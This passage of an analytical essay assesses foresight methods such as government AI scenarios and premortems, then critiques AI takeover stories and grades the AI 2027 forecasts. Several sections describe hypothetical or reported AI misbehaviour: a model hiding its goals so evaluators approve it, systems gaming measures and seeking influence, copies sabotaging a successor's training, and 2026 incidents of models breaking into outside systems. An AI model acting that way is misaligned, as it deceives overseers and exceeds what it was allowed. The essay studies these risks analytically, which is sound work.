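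Other evidence comes from managers' own opinions. Wilkinson and Kupers cite René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz's survey of 77 large companies, which found that foresight improved firms' ability to notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. Wilkinson and Kupers also report that 65 percent of companies in a survey by the consultancy Bain expected to use scenario planning in 2011. This shows that managers expect scenario planning to help, but that might be because they have heard the story about Shell.

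Some organisations also use a method's name without following its procedure. Klein and two investment specialists made this complaint about premortems on Wall Street in *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid* (Klein, Sonkin and Johnson, 2019). An analyst who only lists the risks of buying a share, for instance, has not assumed that the investment failed, so laboratory results for premortems would be weak evidence of how useful that list is.

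### American exercises for national security

The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report about every four years from 1997 to 2021. Some editions used fictional narrators. In the 2017 edition, *Paradox of Progress*, an economist and the mayor of a Canadian city each look back over about twenty years. The economist mentions a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced international travel.

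Covid-19 arrived about three years earlier than that, when the United States was short of masks and tests. The warning was good, but a warning in a public report doesn't make any official responsible for buying masks. A larger stockpile wouldn't have proved that the report worked either, because health officials had been warning about pandemics for years.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, moved to close the Strategic Futures Group, the office that produced the reports. Her office said a draft of the next edition violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Whether or not that accusation was fair, planners who question a government's assumptions need that government's support to continue, just as Shell's planners needed the support of their managers.

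RAND's "Day After" exercises in the 1990s brought officials closer to a decision. Officials started in the middle of an imagined future crisis, then moved ahead to a point where it had become much worse. Finally, they returned to the present and discussed what the government should do to prevent or prepare for it. One series in 1995 covered hypothetical attacks on American computer networks during a confrontation in the Persian Gulf.

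In July 1996, President Clinton set up a commission to protect critical infrastructure, including computer networks. The exercises may have helped prompt this, since many participants held senior positions. But the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had also led officials to review how well the country protected its infrastructure, so the government might have created the commission without any exercise.

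### The UK's AI scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science first wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023, working quickly to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how staff chose the scenarios with help from more than 70 experts. They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

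The team then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

This made the task manageable, but it removed 19 combinations because the people involved found them implausible. The American officers who dismissed an attack on Hawaii in 1940 had also relied on their sense of what was plausible. In the vote, experts chose scenarios that differed from one another, which may not be the ones that would most damage the government's existing plans.

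The Government Office for Science replaced the earlier set of scenarios in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. The new report keeps most of the method but treats job losses separately from the use of AI, so it has six uncertainties and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each one.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
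| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to mid-2026. Even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems available then.

Officials could use these futures to examine the testing law. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete, and open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, so a law that covers only a few large developers would miss much of the danger. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users. There are few developers to inspect, but Britain depends on them and has little leverage if they refuse. In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its goals so well that attempts to fix it appear to work, and evaluators might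 approve the system even if they followed the law exactly.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so comparing them shows how much depends on factors other than the speed of progress. The set is less helpful on takeoff because its only future with a capability score of 5 also has the lowest security score. If a policy fails there, the cause could be either the speed of AI progress or misalignment. Officials could separate the two problems by adding a future like the one in the 2023 set that combined top capability with a safety score of 4.

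The 2023 and 2026 teams both wrote their scenarios "policy off", with no new action by the UK government, because officials could not see what difference a British testing law made if the scenario already included it. The 2023 team acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The 2026 set added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

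Because the scenarios leave out new British policy, they also leave out how anyone would react to it. They describe what American companies do when Britain does nothing new, but not whether those companies would obey a testing law, fight it in court or stop selling their best models in Britain. Officials have to add these reactions themselves, perhaps by writing a future history that starts inside one of the scenarios.

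The Government Office for Science gave its five scenarios no probabilities. It argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of outcomes is unknown. The scenarios also overlap. The real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so percentages that added up to 100 would be misleading.

That is a reasonable defence, but officials still need some idea of how likely each future is when they decide what to spend. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth the money if the chance of Take-Off is above 5 percent. Stress-testing can show that the measure would work in that future, but not whether the chance is above 5 percent.

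Departments still judge which scenarios are likely. In a case study in the 2026 update, the Department of Health and Social Care took high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI was no longer in doubt and that the important question for health was how Britain would use it. That assumption about capability may well be right, but it is a forecast, and it excluded both scenarios in which progress slows. A hospital plan that relied on AI doing most office work by 2030 could succeed in all three chosen scenarios and still fail in Slow Burn, one of the two left out.

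### Has British policy changed?

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the update that departments have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. The update also says the scenarios are in regular demand. Officials evidently find them useful, perhaps because with a shared set each department doesn't have to write its own.

The health case study gives the most detail about how a department used the scenarios. Staff adapted them for health, interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts, and used the answers to improve them. They wanted to find actions that would make sense in several futures. However, the case study does not identify a policy that the department adopted, dropped or altered, so it does not show whether the scenarios led to better health policy.

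A department could answer part of that question with little effort by writing down its plan before the exercise and publishing what it changed afterwards. For the testing law, officials might record that they added a power to delay launches because the law had failed in Take-Off. Readers still would not know whether an ordinary meeting would have produced the same amendment. If several departments were planning to use the scenarios, some could start a few months later and serve as a comparison.

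*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that the update recommends backcasting as well as stress-testing. The update also includes a question for departments about what they would monitor to know which future was approaching, and it suggests testing plans against shocks. In one example, safety checks agreed by governments and AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every possible use. Starting with that failure would amount to a premortem of the testing law.

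### Structured analysis and two minutes of training

Intelligence agencies have used similar methods for years, including "What If?" analysis and the key assumptions check. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce of RAND found that American agencies had not systematically evaluated whether these techniques worked. In a small pilot study, they found that intelligence reports using the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This helps if analysts had been overlooking something important, but it does not necessarily make their reports more accurate.

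*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) explained how the techniques could make judgments worse. Many biases have an opposite, so a technique that corrects overconfidence can push a cautious analyst into underconfidence. Breaking a problem into parts can also add inconsistency, because the analyst makes more judgments, and each might differ on another day.

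In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

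Some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to greater caution. Both groups would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

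Unlike the exercises at Shell or in the UK government, this one had a randomly chosen comparison group and questions with known answers. But each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the benefit lasted. Most of the questions were about current facts rather than future events. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, although that may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

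Some officials are already too cautious. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. An agency should therefore check its staff's calibration before telling them to be less certain.

The training and the imagined histories also serve different purposes. An official who lowers the testing law's chance of success from 90 percent to 60 percent may have a more accurate estimate, but still won't know that the bill gives evaluators no power to stop a launch, which a premortem might reveal.

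## What do stories of AI takeover and failed alignment assume?

In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) set out a plan for a group to write plausible future histories of AI and then criticise the implausible parts of one another's work. The sample criticisms included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a question about why and how twenty nations had promised one another not to build AI agents.

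Both criticisms are about how people would respond to AI, and stories of takeover depend heavily on that response. If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, nobody has time to respond, and the author only has to explain how the AI became so powerful. If this takes years, the author must also explain why people kept using AI when they could see the danger. A story of slow takeover can therefore assume less powerful AI, but it has to assume more pressure on companies and governments to keep using it.

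### A model that hides its goals

The fastest stories tend to involve one model and one developer. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. While they control it, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe, and sometimes by secretly manipulating them. Once copies of Alex do most of the important work and people can no longer correct them, Alex no longer has a reason to behave safely.

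Cotra's story assumes that developers can't tell a safe model from one that is pretending to be safe, while the testing law assumes that evaluators can. Evaluators would catch Alex before its release if they could read a model's goals from its internal activity. If they can only watch what it does, Alex passes, and retraining the models that fail may make them better at passing.

### Giving control away

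Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought failure would probably look less like a surprise attack than a gradual loss of control. His *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories in which people lose control of AI as they spread it through the economy. He called them "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper scenario begins with goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first this may prevent crimes, but later the AI discourages complaints and hides the force's failures because that is easier. Officials notice and change the measure, perhaps several times, until the system is too complex for anyone to correct. The same thing happens in companies and legislatures. People get richer for a while, and most of them may never agree that something has gone badly wrong.

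This could happen only if AI learned to exploit measures faster than people improved them. Governments can already check police figures by asking a random sample of people whether they have been victims of a crime. If such checks keep working, a government can let AI do more and audit the results. If AI can also influence the survey answers, the government has to limit how much work it hands over, which costs far more than auditing.

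In the bang scenario, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training doesn't weed them out, because performing well helps them gain influence, and developers who favour systems that seem trustworthy give them a reason to appear trustworthy. Small failures occur, such as an automated company running off with its money. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few systems, their failure disrupts others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano adds that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never experience a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

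Christiano's "bang" scenario requires many AI systems to fail together. Suppose a country relies on ten AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the systems share the same flaw, it could be as high as 10 percent. A country that expects shared flaws should make sure its hospitals, power grids and armed forces can work without AI, but Christiano warns that reducing this dependence might be very expensive.

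Taking work back from AI would also get harder with time. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared widespread AI to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated their work to such a workforce, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from taking the work back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that institutions have served people reasonably well because the institutions needed them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. For over a century, about 60 percent of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and become less responsive to its citizens, as some governments funded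 by oil are. Automated security forces would also be less likely than human ones to refuse an order to break up a protest.

A universal basic income might not solve the economic part of this problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution by the state would give the government economic leverage over its citizens just as they were losing their economic leverage over the government.

Whether Kulveit and colleagues are right depends on how much institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Governments pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because those people vote. If votes and laws could protect everyone this way, a basic income might be enough. Otherwise, governments would have to keep people necessary, for instance by restricting what AI may own or decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such limits but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, since a country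 that gives up the benefits of AI on its own may fall behind the others. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

### Competition as the cause

Competition explains even more of the outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021). In his "Production Web" story, companies buy software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another. They sell people cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they've caused harm, and regulators can't follow what they are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are a threat, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need to survive.

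Critch then rewrites the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or lose importance. In a faster version, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories in less than two years, having won over the public by giving away houses and food.

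Critch's stories vary which job or institution AI takes over first, but competition remains in every version and the ending is the same. Other authors could vary their own stories in this way to find the assumptions the ending depends on, since it doesn't depend on any detail that can change without affecting it. But Critch wrote every version knowing how it would end, so the rewriting shows what the argument relies on without showing that it is correct.

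Competition alone may not be enough, either. It explains why companies automate, but not why they would destroy their own shareholders' drinking water. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners could automate everything without doing that. Critch's companies go further because their AI systems have opaque goals that came from training them to be productive. If the story depends mainly on misalignment, the testing law addresses the right problem. If it depends mainly on competition, a country could approve only well-behaved models and still lose control, because companies with aligned AI might harm people who own no shares in them. The country would then need agreements with others on how far companies could remove people from their decisions.

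Christiano similarly says in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that he could cut almost any of the factors he mentions and some risk would remain. That makes his argument harder to refute by attacking a single step. But "some risk" could be small, and the argument may still fail if several factors are removed.

### Too many dangers at once

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research once expected something like Christiano's account. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he describes a messier outcome, which is his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, not for how AI will turn out overall. At least three developers are within six months of one another. Their models regularly try to turn off safeguards and deceive users, but the failures never seem serious enough to justify stopping. Developers admit the failures but keep using the models because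 they are so good at coding.

AI then takes six months to three years to go from transforming the economy to far exceeding human ability. The risks of war, misuse, a power grab by a company or country, and a rogue AI rise together. Hobbhahn doesn't say which one causes the catastrophe. Everyone acts understandably under the pressure they face and blames someone else.

The scenario depends on the race being close. A company with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken long before it finished. A promise by one company to pause would therefore achieve little, and the leading developers would have to slow down together. Hobbhahn himself finds the scenario unsatisfying because it offers no single event to work backward from, so it's hard to know what to prevent first.

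| Story | Speed | AI systems and developers | Deliberate deception? | Early warnings? | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Fast | Many copies of one model from one developer | Yes, during training | Few, because the model looks safe | Learn its goals before relying on it |
| Whimper | Slow | Many of both | Yes, to score well on measures | Unease, but no clear alarm | Check results independently and delegate less |
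| Bang | Slow, then sudden | Many of both | Yes, to gain influence | Small failures | Keep essential services able to run without AI |
| Production Web | Slow, with a faster version | Many competing companies | Not essential | Yes, but cheap goods weaken the response | Limit competition to automate |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow | Many of both | Not needed | Measurable trends | Keep institutions dependent on people |
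| Catastrophe through chaos | Six months to three years | At least three close rivals | Often | Many, and people get used to them | Slow down together |

### People who do too little

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that stories of gradual decline include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. They extend current trends but leave out organised opposition, conflict and the effects of expectation. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and the expectation of superhuman AI could likewise cause upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

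Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politicians and the public, and that automated security forces would make protest less effective. But companies and governments would gain most of these powers late in the process. People could resist earlier, while companies still needed workers and governments still needed human soldiers. Early resistance might not make the outcome safer, though, because a conflict could set off the sudden loss of control that Christiano calls a "bang".

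Forecasters made a comparable mistake during the Covid pandemic. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author overestimated the difference lockdowns would make between countries. People in places without lockdowns also stayed at home when they read about crowded hospitals. One reader called this kind of error "sleepwalk bias", meaning underestimating how much people react to dangers they can see.

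The same essay shows that AI stories have also erred in the opposite direction. Early discussions focused on whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet, but companies connected their models to the internet themselves because customers would pay for it. The public was more alarmed by AI than many writers had expected, while companies were less cautious. Making everyone in a story more careful would therefore make its portrayal of the public more realistic but its portrayal of companies less so.

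Someone had already published the missing possibility. A reader replied to the essay that he had discussed the commercial incentives to release AI in 2015 and again in 2018. Another reader, who owned the book containing the 2018 discussion, complained that it was hidden in chapter 22.

### How writing changed one author's views

Writing a story can also lead its author to question an assumption. In 2025, a member of the team behind AI 2027 spent three Sundays writing a history in which takeoff begins in 2032. In the story, China mass-produces advanced chips on its own machines by 2027, the author's median guess at the time. After talking to experts, the author thought there was only about a 30 percent chance of this happening so soon. The author also changed their mind about how companies would collect data to train robots, and about China's lead over the United States in robots, which they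 now put at four to ten times.

These changes came from research the story prompted, so an ordinary list of questions might have worked as well. Writing two versions of what happened after 2032 had a more distinctive benefit. It led the author to conclude that a fast takeoff would favour the United States, which starts with more computing power, while a slow one would give China time to use its factories and robots. An American official who wants to slow AI down would need to consider that possibility.

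In the fast version, a superintelligent AI begins by loving humanity, gets bored after a few months and eventually destroys the Earth. Kokotajlo asked why it would get bored, and suggested that its values might instead drift as its copies developed their own culture over what would be a century for them. His version is more troubling for the testing law than Alex is, because even evaluators who could read the model's goals perfectly would approve it if it had no harmful goals when they tested it.

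### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 give some indication of which assumptions are realistic. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to attack a real software project. Anthropic also examined other incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. It found that the models in those incidents had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to conceal what they were doing.

This behaviour resembles the beginning of Christiano's whimper, in which a system pursues the goal people gave it and ignores what they meant. It also fits Hobbhahn's scenario, because the failures were alarming but didn't cause enough harm to force developers to stop. The American government's response also fits, since the order President Trump signed in June kept pre-release testing voluntary.

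Other evidence counts against the most extreme version of the race. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, which shows that a leading company can give up some sales for safety. But Hobbhahn's scenario depends on companies being unwilling to halt research, which is much harder than holding back a product.

The incidents fit Alex less well. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger to complete its assigned task, while Alex deceives its own developers to protect goals they never gave it. Models have some of the abilities Alex would need, since they often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes act on it. But a model that hid its goals successfully would not appear in a list of incidents. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a model exists, and a 10 percent chance that the investigation would expose it if it did. Finding nothing should lower the 50 percent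 estimate only to about 47 percent.

The incidents also cannot show how any of the stories would end, because they happened while people could still switch the models off, and nearly every story includes such a period. Small, recoverable failures come before both Christiano's bang and decades in which people learn to manage AI safely. Later events would be more informative. A model that pursued a goal of its own only when it thought nobody was watching would support Cotra's account. Countries relaxing their rules to attract automated companies would support Critch's, and governments neglecting their citizens as tax revenue shifted from wages to AI profits would support that of Kulveit and colleagues.

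### Do the stories make AI too powerful?

Sceptics can object that all these stories exaggerate what AI could do. The research group AI Impacts considers stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI building deadly factories. Chaos theory rules out such a plan, because tiny disturbances make some events unpredictable to any intelligence. AI Impacts adds that many people don't find this argument decisive. The argument doesn't affect the Production Web, for example, in which companies only have to be better at business than their rivals.

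Ordinary delays are a more general obstacle. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* points out that an AI-run company would have to refine physical designs, run trials and win regulatory approval while its competitors lobbied against it. These delays are a serious problem for a story in which one AI gets rich in a few months, but they matter less if thousands of companies have been using AI for years and already own the factories.

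Readers of the LessWrong essay argued over whether people could simply unplug the first AIs slightly smarter than humans. One thought they could, because such AIs would have no bodies or legal rights and would rely on people to maintain their computers, probably for at least a few years, until capable robots were common. Another replied that AIs could get people to act for them. A third suggested that a rogue AI might stay inside the company that built it and interfere with the training of its more powerful successor.

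The sceptics' point about robots also applies to the slow stories, though for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI replaces people in almost every kind of work, even though it doesn't have to defeat anyone. If robots remained expensive, governments and companies would still need human workers, who would keep some bargaining power.

If the unplugging argument is right, evaluators working under the testing law could safely study a slightly superhuman model for months. But if the model might interfere with its successor, the evaluators would also have to check what its copies were doing on the company's own computers.

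## How accurate have detailed histories of AI's future been?

Nobody can yet check how the takeover stories end, but many of the dates in Kokotajlo's histories have now passed. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, he predicted much of the technology correctly but misjudged much of the politics. For most of the time since *AI 2027* was published, events moved more slowly than it described, but by November 2026 its authors thought that AI was speeding up AI research earlier than they had written. Both records look good compared with those of most forecasters. They are weak evidence about an AI takeover, though, because few of the predictions whose dates have passed concern the steps leading to one.

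### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong in 2021

Kokotajlo published his first history in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year.

| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers this in 2023 | Both happened | Right |
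| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| By 2025, developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Models reasoned at length and worked in groups | Right |
| AI assistants finally arrive in 2026 | They did | Right |
| Developers produce agents by training chatbots on games such as Diplomacy | They used maths, coding and web research | Right about agents, wrong about the method |
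| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories ran late | Wrong |
| AI propaganda spreads widely, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives use separate internets | Neither happened on that scale | Wrong |
| Chatbots and people develop a shared story about what chatbots are and want | Some signs of it | Too vague to grade |

Kokotajlo made his technical predictions by asking what developers would obviously try next. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, which developers now call chain of thought. Several chatbots can divide up a task and check one another's work, in groups that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

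Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about what people would do with the technology. In 2021 he thought technology companies were favouring the left when they moderated content, and he expected them to do this more effectively with AI until their opponents built their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies became neutral or changed sides. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. Developers could have built this, but processing the images is expensive and the feature would have earned them little. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side.

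Some of the claims are hard to grade because Kokotajlo never said what would count against them. He admitted that his predictions about chip factories had too few numbers. He first said he had basically missed on propaganda, but later said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The propaganda prediction deserves no credit because it is compatible with either result. He could have made it testable in 2021 by naming a measure, such as the share of political posts that bots would write.

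Collier and Kokotajlo also chose which claims to discuss, and the essay impressed them both. Kokotajlo mentioned in passing that he had predicted no self-driving cars. Neither compared this prediction with the driverless taxis already carrying passengers in several American cities. A stricter test would have someone who had not read the news since 2021 list every claim in the essay, and a different person grade the list.

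### How the team wrote AI 2027

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same forward method with more people and more checking. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 people. They also published research on separate questions, such as when AI would automate coding and what goals it would have. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the story in a livelier style.

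The authors were not aiming for any particular ending when they wrote the first one, the "race" ending. They then added a "slowdown" branch, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome starting from roughly the same premises. The two endings therefore don't carry equal weight as forecasts. The authors arrived at the race by asking what would happen next, but they chose the hopeful ending in advance and looked for a way to reach it, as in a backcast.

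Many readers took 2027 to be the date the authors expected. Kokotajlo did consider it the most likely single year, but by publication his median, the date by which he thought the event had a 50 percent chance of happening, had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that other members of the team had later medians, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The most likely year can come well before the median because delays have no upper limit. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 10 percent and 2030 5 percent, and spread the remaining 50 percent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2030.

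Writing forward also tends to produce dates that are too early. An author who gives every step its most likely length leaves out delays, and a long series of steps will probably include at least one.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This speed depends on several assumptions, and critics dispute all of them.

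The scenario also depends on faster coding leading to faster research. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments, which need scarce computer chips, so doubling the speed of coding speeds up research by much less than double. The archive page *ai 2027*, which collects passages from Alexander's blog, gives the scenario's answer to this objection. Better researchers get more out of the same chips, and about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If AI sped up that half tenfold with the same number of chips, overall progress would be about five times as fast. This assumes that AI can find new algorithms ten times faster without running many more experiments, which the critics doubt.

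AI systems also need what researchers call taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at this, though only on tasks whose answers researchers could check.

Next, skill at AI research has to carry over to almost everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people with later forecasts disagree with this step. An AI could become the world's best AI researcher and still lack the data to run a factory or negotiate a treaty. Finally, governments and companies have to let all this happen. The authors' forecasts now explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. That makes them clearer but harder to prove wrong, since a late result could always be due to a deliberate slowdown.

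The story's dates came from a separate model of AI progress, which relied heavily on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The main dispute about the model was whether the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate or each doubling would take less time than the last.

The choice makes a large difference. If AI can do 15-minute tasks and automating coding requires 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, then the time horizon must double 13 times. At six months per doubling, that would take six and a half years. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, it would take about three years and nine months, and the time horizon would become infinite after five years. A modeller who picks the second curve has therefore determined much of the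 forecast before considering how good today's AI is.

The authors have conceded much of this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, and people strongly disagree about how far the doublings will speed up. In December 2025 the team had already replaced the model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

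The old model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coding, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had used 2030 because he suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes. The authors' remaining defence is that by August 2026 they had three methods that gave similar dates, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. But the same few people chose the numbers that went into each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

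### Is AI 2027 ahead of events or behind them?

The authors have graded their own scenario several times.

| Date in 2026 | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Progress on a range of measures since publication | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| July | A preliminary update | About 75% |
| August | Progress on a revised range of measures | 70–90% |
| November | How much AI is speeding up AI progress at Anthropic | Five months ahead |

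The February grade comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a milestone due 20 months after AI 2027's publication would arrive after about 31 months. The project calculated that, at this pace, the takeoff it had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and research staff slowed.

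That average covers very different results. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. For time horizons, the grade depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was 104 percent as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 66 percent as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

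The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent. The authors preferred to average the categories, which gave a lower figure. Critics have pointed out that even this may be generous. The authors estimated that AI's speedup of AI research, the measure most central to the story, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level.

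Part of the rise between February and August may come from a change in which predictions the authors counted. By August they had dropped the older ones, including those about mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had done badly.

The November result came from a different kind of evidence, an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies'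 models are included.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. (They probably treated the speedups as multiplying, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for only about half of AI progress, that would make AI progress as a whole about 1.45 times as fast. On that rough calculation, a real figure of 1.7 would put events ahead of the story.

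The grades can all be correct because the earlier ones measure how far AI has come and the November one measures how fast it is moving. AI can be behind the predicted level and still be advancing faster than predicted for that point, and it will catch up if the extra speed lasts. The earlier grades also cover the whole industry and include measures such as revenue, while the November one covers one cause of progress at one company.

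Tadepalli doubts that AI contributed so much. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli also distrusts reports that AI makes Anthropic's staff many times faster. By his calculation, a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When asked about a similar trade, OpenAI's researchers typically answered 40 percent of headcount, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

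If METR is right, the authors' own model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4 percent. Either the model underestimated the acceleration or the estimate for Anthropic is too high, and the authors mostly concluded that the model was wrong.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts had already changed a lot. The table shows the dates by which they thought AI had a 50 percent chance of fully automating coding.

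| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

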